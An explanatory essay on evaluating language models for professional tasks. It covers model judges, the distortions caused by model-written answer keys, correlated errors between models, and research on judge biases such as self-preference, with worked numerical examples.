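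ProfBench mostly measures whether an answer covers the expected points. Its experts classed 63% of their criteria as reasoning, but the paper's example of a reasoning criterion is that the answer "States that vaccines are one of the most successful and cost-effective health investments". A model can satisfy this with one sentence. The judge doesn't see the question, so every criterion has to make sense without it. But the benchmark doesn't reward padding much. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write more briefly, its answers became 31% shorter and its score fell by only three points.

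PRBench captures somewhat more judgement, because its negative criteria can penalise an answer for discussing an irrelevant law or giving harmful advice. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria they checked. However, Akyürek and colleagues found that Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got similar scores in finance, although Kimi's answers were much shorter. The scores don't reflect that a client who wanted a short memo would prefer Kimi's answers.

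XpertBench deliberately leaves out much of the judgement by removing tasks whose grading relied on subjective preference and choosing typical tasks over edge cases. This makes the grading more reliable, but it excludes the sort of task the lawyer most wants to test. In the benchmark's sample finance rubric, eight of the twelve criteria require a particular number or name.

EuroExec comes closest to grading judgement, because experts rank whole answers as well as checking them against a list. It is also the only one of the four to grade experts' own answers the same way. Experts solved 92.4% of a set of 33 tasks, and Fable 5 solved 39.4% of the same tasks. That figure is fairer to compare with the experts' score than Fable 5's overall 56.9%.

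Some of that gap comes from the design, which favours the humans in two ways. The people who wrote the 33 answers had also written the checklists, so their answers contained the items on the checklists. Each question or checklist had also been rewritten, about 30 times on average, until Claude Haiku 4.5 could meet no more than 60% of the items. But the other experts, who graded blind, also ranked the human answer first 74% of the time, which is harder to explain by the checklists alone.

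### Checking a model judge against people

A firm can't spend five hours of an expert's time on every question, so it will probably want a model judge for at least some criteria. The guide on hamel.dev recommends first collecting 100 to 200 answers for each kind of failure and having an expert mark each answer pass or fail. The user shows the judge 10% to 20% of these answers as examples. Another 40% to 45% are a development set, which the user uses to compare the judge's verdicts with the expert's and rewrite the judge's instructions. The rest are a test set, which the user doesn't touch until the instructions are final.

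Twenty tasks, three models and three runs give the lawyer 180 memos, which is enough for one kind of failure. All the memos for one contract should go into the same set, because otherwise the test set will contain near copies of memos the lawyer used to adjust the judge.

Overall agreement is a misleading way to report the result. Suppose the test set has 100 memos, and the expert says that 10 of them fail to connect clause 14 with the sale. The judge catches 8 of these 10 and wrongly fails 9 of the 90 good memos, so its verdicts match the expert's on 89. A judge that passed every memo would match on 90 and catch none of the failures. The lawyer therefore needs one rate for missed failures (2 of 10, or 20%) and another for false alarms (9 of 90, or 10%). If missing this failure could lose the client a sale, the lawyer may accept more false alarms to catch more failures.

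The two rates can also correct the judge's totals. If the judge catches 80% of real failures, wrongly fails 10% of good memos, and marks 24% of a new model's memos as failures, the estimated true failure rate is (24 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 20%. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new model's memos, so it's worth having the expert label a few of those too.

Both rates can be poor. Shankar and colleagues tested automatic checks, some of which used a model as the judge, on two tasks. For summaries of medical calls, the checks caught 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. For product descriptions, they caught 73% but wrongly failed 39%. GPT-4 wrote these checks in 2024, so newer models may do better.

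On narrow criteria, newer model judges can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In PRBench, two experts and several models decided whether answers to 101 tasks met each criterion. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589 between the two experts and averaged 0.603 between o4-mini and the experts. But these were yes-or-no questions about clearly described content, and graders can agree on those much more easily than on whether twelve objections are too many for this client.

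EuroExec tested DeepSeek V4 Pro as a judge on harder questions of that sort. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.47 with an individual expert's, compared with 0.34 between two experts. Arnal and colleagues consider this misleading because the judge exaggerated the differences between models. It gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54 and Mistral Large 2.72, while the experts' averages were 4.14 and 3.04. But a rank correlation depends only on order, so larger gaps alone wouldn't raise it. The judge may have been more consistent than any one expert. It also put all six models in the same order as the experts did, which is what someone choosing a model needs. Its scores would still be a bad guide to whether the best model is good enough.

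Judges do better when they are shown what a good answer looks like. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 models reference answers and grading guidelines for questions about images. This more than doubled the judges' correlation with the average of five human graders, raising it above the 0.55 that individual people achieved. Reference answers helped most. The judges still often made errors by favouring longer answers, so the lawyer should still use code to check the word count. A judge that relies on a reference answer will also repeat its mistakes.

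## What happens to the scores when a strong model's answers are the answer key?

Writing 100 reference answers could take the lawyer weeks, while a leading model could produce them in an hour or two. Most would probably be right, and the scores based on them would look normal. But the wrong answers can take many points from one candidate and give another points it shouldn't get.

### An answer key is not a baseline

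Researchers use "reference" to mean two things. So far it has meant an answer that counts as correct, which a candidate can at best match. It can also mean a baseline answer, like o3-mini's in the Stanford study of 143 kinds of work, which is there only for comparison, so a candidate can beat it. The answer-key advice doesn't apply to baselines, because nobody assumes they're right.

The choice of baseline can still distort a ranking. If a very strong baseline beats two weaker candidates on every question, for example, they tie at zero. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) studied AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a model judge compares each candidate's answers with a baseline model's. It compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.86 over all models, but only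 0.19 for pairs of models whose AlpacaEval scores were less than two points apart. Trying 20 baselines produced no clear rule for picking a good one.

### How errors in the key change a score

Suppose the lawyer has 100 contracts and asks of each which clause, if any, lets the customer cancel when the software company changes owners. Each question has one right answer, and a candidate gets a point for naming the same clause as the key. There are five possible results for each question:

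| Candidate's answer | Key's answer | Really correct? | Gets a point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | No | No |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | No |
| Wrong, same as the key | Wrong | No | Yes |
| Wrong, different from the key | Wrong | No | No |

The third row is a correction, where the candidate gets right what the key got wrong. The fourth is a shared error. A candidate's true accuracy is the total of the first and third rows, and its measured score is the total of the first and fourth. Therefore:

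measured score = true accuracy + shared errors − corrections

The model that wrote the key scores 100%, however many of its answers are wrong, because the key consists of its own answers. If it answers the questions again, it may score slightly less, since its answers vary between runs. Any other model is marked wrong when it gives the right answer to a question and the key has a wrong one.

Now suppose the key is right on 80 of the 100 contracts. In the other 20, the right to cancel is hidden in a definition near the end, and the key names the ordinary termination clause instead. Two models take the test:

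| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 contracts where the key is right | 78 | 76 |
| Right on the 20 where the key is wrong (corrections) | 1 | 14 |
| Same wrong answer as the key (shared errors) | 18 | 2 |
| True accuracy | 79 | 90 |
| Measured score | 96 | 78 |

Model B is 11 points better than A but scores 18 points lower against this answer key. The lawyer would choose A, and a lead that large wouldn't look like luck. Testing 1,000 contracts in the same proportions wouldn't help, because A would still lead by 18 points and the larger sample would give the lawyer even more reason to trust the wrong result.

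B's low score is partly unavoidable. A model that answered all 100 questions correctly would score 80, because the key is wrong on the other 20. A model that is right on 95 can score at most 85, because at least 15 of its correct answers must be to questions where the key is wrong. Above 80 correct answers, each additional one lowers a model's highest possible score by a point.

The same thing can happen when the lawyer compares setups. Suppose the lawyer gives the model that wrote the key new instructions to read the definitions first, and this fixes 10 of its 20 errors without causing new ones. Its true accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but its measured score falls from 100% to 90%. The lawyer would conclude that the new instructions made the model worse and go back to the old ones.

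Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, made a similar argument about search engines. He works at NIST, whose long-running search tests rely on people to decide which documents are relevant. In his view, no system can outperform the answer key, so if a model writes the key, no other system can score higher than that model. Scoring a system against another system's output measures how similar the two are. He adds that if a model were good enough to judge relevance, people could use it as the search engine.

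Soboroff's ceiling also applies to keys that people write. If the lawyer made 20 mistakes in the key, a perfect model would again score 80. But A scored 96 partly by repeating 18 of the strong model's errors, and models often make the same mistakes. A candidate may be less likely to repeat a mistake the lawyer made out of tiredness.

The arithmetic is less exact for open-ended work such as the clause 14 memo. A good memo can lose marks for differing from a reference that is also good, and a judge may give partial credit or ignore the reference. Still, the more closely the judge follows the reference, the more a candidate gains by resembling the model that wrote it.

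### Do the errors affect every model equally?

Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* that a flawed answer key can still rank models correctly. GPT-5 Mini wrote the benchmark's 57,750 engineering questions and their answers. Seven models each answered about a tenth of the questions, and three model judges scored the responses from 1 to 5 against GPT-5 Mini's answers. Naser and colleagues acknowledge that people haven't verified the key, but say that its errors "affect all models equally" and so don't distort the ranking.

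This can be true. Let k be the share of questions that the key gets right and a the share that a candidate gets right. Suppose the candidate is just as likely to be right where the key is wrong as where it is right. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability m, and that m is the same for every candidate. On a right-or-wrong test, the candidate's expected score is then:

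ak + m(1 − a)(1 − k)

If k is 0.8 and m is one third, a model with a true accuracy of 79% scores about 65%, and one with 90% scores about 73%. The gap shrinks from 11 points to 8, but the better model still scores higher. Under these conditions, any key that is right more than half the time should keep the models in the right order, given enough questions.

The order can also stay correct when these conditions don't hold exactly. The key changes each model's score by the model's shared errors minus its corrections. It adds 17 points to A's score and takes 12 from B's, a difference of 29, which exceeds B's true lead of 11. If B's true lead were only two points, a difference of three would reverse the order. A flawed key is therefore most likely to reverse the order when the candidates are close, as the last few models on a shortlist usually are.

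Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this amount directly. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with known answers from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. They took the most accurate model from each of several companies, scored the other models against its answers, and subtracted each model's true accuracy from its score. Each answer key raised the scores of models less accurate than the one that produced it and lowered the scores of more accurate models. Some keys raised the scores of models from the same company especially.

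So errors in the key did not affect all models equally. They don't necessarily reverse a ranking, because raising weak models' scores and lowering strong models' scores may only narrow the gap. But two equally accurate models can get different scores if only one is related to the model that wrote the key. Kim and colleagues recommend using some questions with known answers to check the error separately for each candidate and key.

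*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compares rankings of search systems based on a model's relevance labels with rankings based on people's. The two agreed less as the comparison narrowed to the best systems, and some systems fell by as many as 50 places. Many differences between systems also appeared statistically significant with the model's labels but not with people's.

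An older experiment shows that an answer key can distort the scores even when no relative of a candidate wrote it. In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues labelled a random selection of the documents returned by competing search engines as relevant. Scored against those labels, the best engines looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained that the random labels had favoured documents that many engines found, whereas the best engines did well by finding documents that the others missed.

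### How the ERI benchmark checked its key

Naser and colleagues have three more arguments for their ranking. The first is that the model that wrote the key, the models they tested and the judges share no training pipeline. But GPT-5 won with an average of 4.48, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31, and GPT-5 comes from the same company and model family as GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 may well have deserved to win, but we can't tell from the scores how much of its lead came from giving the same wrong answers as GPT-5 Mini.

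The ranking stayed the same whichever of the three judges did the scoring. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on one judge's preferences. But all three judges used the same reference answers, so their agreement doesn't show that those answers were right.

The other two arguments rely on agreement between the strongest models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions. Naser and colleagues reason that if a reference had been wrong, at least one of the three would have disagreed with it and lost marks. These models scored 3 or below on only 1.7% of the questions, which Naser and colleagues treat as an upper limit on the share of references containing made-up information.

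If that limit were right, it would strongly support GPT-5's first place. A wrong reference can change a model's score on one question by at most 4 points, so errors in 1.7% of the references could change its average by at most 0.07. Even if the errors raised GPT-5's average and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by that much, they would account for only about 0.14 of GPT-5's 0.17-point lead.

But both arguments hold only if the strongest models don't share the key's errors. Suppose GPT-5 Mini uses the wrong formula for the load on a beam, and the three strongest models use it too. All three get high marks, so the reference passes both checks, and a fourth model that uses the right formula loses marks. The 1.7% mostly counts references that the strongest models disagree with, so it may miss the errors they share. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts verify part of the benchmark, which would give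 a better estimate. For now, their ranking may be right, but their checks don't rule out shared errors that would distort it.

### Judges with right, wrong and missing references

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on how references affect grading. Financial analysts wrote 160 questions about business and finance, each with a full reference answer. One is about how a two-year lease on some telephones affects a company's year-end accounts. Each question and answer took about an hour to write, clean up and check.

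Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test whose reference answers for these questions came from GPT-4. They checked the reference answers and found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got 0, and wrote that the points lie on a line and form no triangle. A model's correct answer of 3 would therefore not match the official key. The researchers corrected all 15 reference answers before continuing.

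Six models then answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response, and a response with any mistake counted as wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of cases where the markers reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models also served as judges. In the main test, a judge saw one correct and one incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It had either no reference, its own answer as the reference, or the human-written one. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect:

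| Questions | Own answer as reference | No reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

Using its own answer as the reference helped GPT-4o judge responses when that answer was right. When the answer was wrong, GPT-4o could barely tell correct responses from incorrect ones, although it judged the same responses well with a human reference. A model-written key therefore does the most harm on questions the model finds hard. The advice to test models on your own work recommends collecting hard questions, so users who follow it have more reason to be careful about the key.

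The evidence that judges do worse with their own wrong answers than with no reference is weaker. The margins of error on 0.16 and 0.30 are nearly 0.1 each, so the ranges overlap slightly. When judges graded one response at a time, GPT-4o's figures were almost equal (0.13 and 0.16), and Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 did somewhat better with their own wrong answers than with no reference. The advantage of a human reference on these questions is much clearer, because it was large for all five judges in both formats.

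Some of that advantage comes from the study's design. The human markers saw the same human references and had instructions to grade as if the reference were correct, even if they found an error in it. A judge with a human reference was therefore using the same key as the markers whose grades it was compared with. The analysts had checked the references carefully, which reduces this concern, but the 0.83 isn't a fully independent measure of correctness.

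Krumdick and colleagues also tested references that they knew to be wrong. People edited the human-written answers to keep the style but change a fact or a step of the reasoning, so that the final answer came out wrong. For comparison, the researchers gave judges references taken from unrelated questions, and answers by GPT-4o that people had confirmed were correct. These are the results for all five judges on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly:

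| Reference given to the judge | Agreement with human markers (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed by people | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

An unrelated reference did no obvious harm, perhaps because judges could tell it was irrelevant. A plausible but wrong reference was much worse than none, mainly because judges used it to reject correct responses. A strong model's mistakes are also likely to look plausible, so this second result is more relevant to someone using its answers as the key.

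Judges sometimes accepted correct responses despite a wrong reference. Most of these cases resulted from bad reasoning, such as a claim that the response and the reference agreed. But GPT-4o occasionally identified the error and overruled the reference. One edited reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity, which pays a regular income, and an IRA, an American retirement account. GPT-4o identified the swap and marked the response correct.

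The confirmed GPT-4o answers did nearly as well as the human-written ones, and the margins of error overlap. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that it matters more whether a reference is correct than whether a person wrote it. A model-written key is therefore a problem mainly when nobody has checked it, though a person still has to do the checking. Krumdick and colleagues also warn that a model can grade its own responses more leniently when its own answers are the references, even if using them improves overall agreement. They didn't test whether any of this changed the ranking of the six models.

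### Do newer judges still follow a wrong reference?

All six models in *No Free Labels* date from 2024. The researchers kept them in the revised version because each new model would have needed another round of expert marking. Other researchers have since given newer judges wrong reference answers, which these judges tend to follow more closely than older ones do.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to short factual questions with wrong ones. For example, they might replace the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. A judge that followed the new reference would accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon". On a set of science questions with randomly substituted answers, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the wrong reference only 49.8% of the time, while GPT-5's matched it 95.3%. GPT-5's figure was at least 95% on all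 four sets of questions.

Lee and colleagues consider this an improvement, because a judge should apply the key it gets, and the key may contain newer facts than the judge's training data. That is reasonable if the key is right. But where an unchecked key written by another model is wrong, GPT-5 will penalise correct answers more consistently than GPT-4o would, so a user can't count on a better judge to catch mistakes in the key. References can also be correct but incomplete, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges relying only on references inherit these gaps.

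A physics experiment at Durham University gives some support to the idea that rankings stay much the same even when the answer key is bad. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark answers to 1,151 school and university questions. Giving the models official solutions brought their marks closer to the human markers'. False solutions made the marks less accurate, but the models still ranked the answers in much the same order as people did.

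But that order ranks individual answers, and GPT-3.5 wrote all 1,151 of them, so the experiment couldn't show whether a false solution would help one candidate model more than another. GPT-3.5 also had no obvious reason to repeat the errors in the false solutions, whereas model A outscored the more accurate model B because it shared so many of the key's errors. A closer test would score several current models against a key written by another current model, then compare the ranking with one from an expert-checked key.

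Yeadon and colleagues also had the models mark 55 scripts of five short physics essays each, which resemble the lawyer's memos more than calculations do. Giving the models marking guidance did not bring their ranking of the scripts closer to the human ranking. Showing them example essays with marks brought their average mark close to the human average, but their ranking still had almost no relation to the human one. The human marks were an uncertain standard for essays, so some of this disagreement may not be due to errors by the models. Even if a judge's average mark looks right after the lawyer gives it a few graded memos, it may still be unable to tell which memo is better.

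## Why does a model-written answer key favour plausible, average answers?

In the example of the 100 contracts, model A outscored the more accurate model B because it repeated 18 of the key's 20 mistakes. Those numbers were imaginary, but there is an argument that real models would overlap in much the same way. It has four premises:

1. A model tends to give typical answers, meaning the most common ones for that kind of question.
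2. Different models tend to give the same typical answers.
3. Graders give more marks to answers that resemble the key.
4. On hard professional tasks, the best answer is often not the typical one.

If all four are true, a key written by a strong model rewards the answers most models would produce and penalises better but less common ones, such as a memo that contests clause 14 when most models would accept it as standard wording.

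Researchers have measured the first two premises, though they disagree about the size of the effects. The third is true by definition for some grading methods, and experiments partly support it for others. The fourth rests mostly on argument.

### How training makes answers more typical

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, 50 times each. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

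One likely cause is the way companies train models on people's preferences. Raters compare answers, and the training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer some answers partly because the text is familiar. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and calculated how likely a base model (a model before this training) was to write each one. Raters tended to find the likelier answer more helpful. The researchers describe this with a formula:

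rating = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model) + noise

α measures how strongly raters prefer typical text, with 0 meaning no preference. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this preference may be justified, since typical text may also be clearer.

Training then magnifies the preference. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the base model's probability raised to the power 1 + α/β, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's true quality. β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose two memos are equally good, and the base model writes the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. If α equals β, the power is 2, so the ratio between them goes from three to one to nine to one, and the trained model writes the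 first memo 90% of the time.

Raters can still choose a better answer if they recognise that it is better. But a rater who overlooked the founders' remark about selling the company might think a memo that accepts clause 14 is as good as one that contests it, and would then be more likely to choose the more typical memo.

Training doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that they can be either less or more varied than the answers the model is supposed to match, depending on the model and the data. Users can also prompt for more variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. This helps less with an answer key, because somebody still has to decide which answer is right.

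### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues also compared answers from different models and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers described time as a river.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original study's models and found that these similarity scores exaggerate the effect. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style even if their ideas differ, so a metaphor about a river and one about a thief can score above 0.8. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models did repeat themselves, but the comparison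 with random pairs made the repetition look much greater than it was. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of the answers from the original study. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the count doesn't show that models are less varied than people.

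Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. They found that the models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did, even after controlling for the structure of the answers.

Business strategy is closer to professional work than metaphors are. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked models to choose sides in seven common business dilemmas. The models mostly chose to make a product distinctive rather than standard, to use technology to help workers rather than replace them, and to favour the long term rather than the short term. Levina (2026) writes that across thousands of simulations, the models almost uniformly chose the same fashionable strategies whatever the company's situation.

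### When models are wrong together

Similar answers are a problem for an answer key only when they contain similar mistakes. Researchers can measure those mistakes on questions with known answers.

Kim and colleagues, who tested models' answers as keys, also counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. On the HELM leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies, so a key written by the most accurate model available is likely to share errors with the other leading models it is used to compare.

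People would probably also choose the same wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, though, because exam writers make some wrong options tempting on purpose. A model-written key would still be a problem, because candidates would get marks for repeating its mistakes. Some of the agreement between accurate models may also not be error at all. If a benchmark's own key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, and accurate models will do this more often.

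A test of legal knowledge found even more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. As an answer key, the vote would be wrong on 48 of the 305 questions and Gemini on 29. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models. But the models were right about 75% of the time on average, and if 15 such models made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

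Some of the shared mistakes came from faults in the questions. A few questions depended on a document the models didn't get or a court ruling from after their training, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Faults like these explain why the models missed several of the ten hardest questions, but probably don't explain most of the shared mistakes.

A user might hope to catch the key's mistakes by having a model from a different company check it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

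p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, the share that both accept is 4%. That share rises to 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26 and to 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36.

Those two correlations are averages measured across 15 open-weight models, the first for pairs from the same family and the second for pairs from different families. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity. By this method, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With a second way of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%). Choosing a checker from another family helped very little, because the accuracy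 of the two models mattered too. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

### Why graders reward familiar answers

If code compares an answer with the key, the score is the answer's closeness to the key, so the third premise is true by definition. Scoring by closeness gives common answers an advantage even when the key isn't especially typical. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) shows why with four-word sentences such as "Joe eats delicious toast". Each position can hold either one common word, with a probability of 10%, or any of 90 rare words, with a probability of 1% each.

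Suppose the reference is a random sentence of this kind, and an answer gets a point for each word that matches. A sentence made of the four common words scores 0.4 points on average, and one made of four rare words scores 0.04. The sentence with the best expected score is therefore bland, and it is also unlike most of the others, since about two-thirds of all the sentences contain no common word. Similarly, if seven in ten of the memos a model might write for the key accept clause 14, an answer that accepts the clause is the most likely to match the key.

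A model judge doesn't have to follow the key this mechanically, but the experiments with wrong references suggest that newer judges mostly do. Judges can also favour some answers for reasons unrelated to the key. The best-known example is self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers or those of related models. High marks alone don't prove self-preference, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with trusted ones, and finds that larger models tend to show less self-preference than smaller ones.

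A model can favour its own answers even when the grading criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that code could check, such as "no commas". Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when the answer was their own. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct.

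Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that take more judgement. Self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, but not every judge favoured its own answers. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was stricter with its own answers than with other models'. The study compared each judge with a vote of five model judges, so these figures are less certain than the ones that code could check.

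Familiar wording may explain part of self-preference. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most of the model judges it tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, regardless of who wrote the answers. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found a similar bias in GPT-4's ratings of summaries, compared with experts' ratings. If this explanation is right, a judge may favour typical writing from any model, not only from related models.

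Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether the training that makes a model's writing more typical also makes it prefer typical writing. They used two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. The models' stories became more predictable: as measured by a model from the other family, they were 7% to 9% less surprising for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point, although the data could not rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

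This weakens the link between the first premise and the third, at least for small models and short stories. Asking the judges to reward originality did not solve the problem. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which text was "more creative", one judge chose a story's words in random order over the story itself 87% of the time.

### Models do better on tests they wrote

Two 2025 studies measured the combined effect of these biases when a model takes a test it wrote. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group to allow for differences in difficulty. The models' relative scores were higher on their own tests than on human-written ones, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

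Suppose the reference group averages 60%, and one model also averages 60% on the human-written tests. Gains of that size would give it about 66% on its own mathematics test and 63% on its own language test.

The researchers then separated the effects of wrong answers in the key, question wording and topic choice. To isolate the answer key, they kept the human-written questions and replaced only the answers with the tested model's own, which raised its relative score by 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language. Question wording accounted for only 15% and 9%, and topic choice for the rest. A firm that writes its own questions but uses a candidate model's answers as the key therefore avoids only the smaller part of the problem.

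The second study, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), used no answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, translated them into English, and graded the translations. Averaged over the four languages, each model ranked its own translations first. On the three-place ranking, Gemini placed itself 0.26 places higher than the other two models placed it, while the gap was 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for Claude. When an independent scoring program did the grading, the gaps fell to 0.12, 0.24 and 0.09 respectively. Models therefore gained some advantage from writing the texts and a further advantage from grading the translations.

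The advantage depended on the language. In a test with ordinary chat requests in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, though GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high. The biases were also mostly small when these models ranked much weaker ones. For an English-speaking lawyer, wrong answers in a model-written key are probably a bigger problem than the judge's bias toward certain writing styles.

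### Is the best answer really untypical?

There is little direct evidence for the fourth premise. A good test would collect answers from experts and models to the same hard tasks and measure how far each expert's answer departs from the models' consensus. Other experts would then judge blind whether the answers that depart further are better. None of these studies ran such a test. EuroExec comes fairly close, since its blind graders usually ranked the human answer first. But the human answers may have won because they were more careful rather than less typical.

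In the Colombian results, the models' majority answer was right on 84% of ordinary legal questions. But when the correct option was "both" or "none of the above", the models regularly chose a specific, plausible option instead. All 15 made this mistake on a question about the composition of Congress. In 43 of the 48 cases where the majority failed, at least one model had the right answer, although with 15 models and four options, one will sometimes be right by luck.

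The business study supports the premise indirectly. If the right strategy depends on the company, an adviser that recommends the same strategy to every company must be wrong for some of them. This doesn't show how often the adviser is wrong, or that an expert would do better.

The best argument for the premise comes from how people choose the tasks. The lawyer logged the hospital contract because the usual reading of clause 14 was wrong for this client. A test built from cases like that consists of tasks on which the typical answer fails, so the premise could be true for the lawyer's test even if it is false for most legal work.

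### Is "average" the right word?

A strong model's typical answer may be better than most professionals' answers. Manrique and colleagues cite a blind study in which 16 American law professors preferred models' short answers to their peers'. This could happen because the training that favours typical text also rewards quality, and because a typical answer leaves out the slips that individuals make. The 15-model vote beat most of its members for a similar reason. "Typical" is therefore a better word than "average", which wrongly suggests that the answers are mediocre.

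But the argument holds even when the key is good. Suppose a model's memo on the hospital contract is better than those of eight lawyers out of ten. It would be excellent advice, but a grader using it as the reference answer would still mark down the two better memos wherever they differ from it.

A narrower claim still holds, which is that a model-written key tends to mark candidates down where they improve on the typical answer. This matters little when the lawyer is ruling out weak models, because they seldom improve on it, but it matters more when the lawyer is choosing between the last few leading models, which are the most likely to do so.

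## When can model-written answers still be used, and are human answers better?

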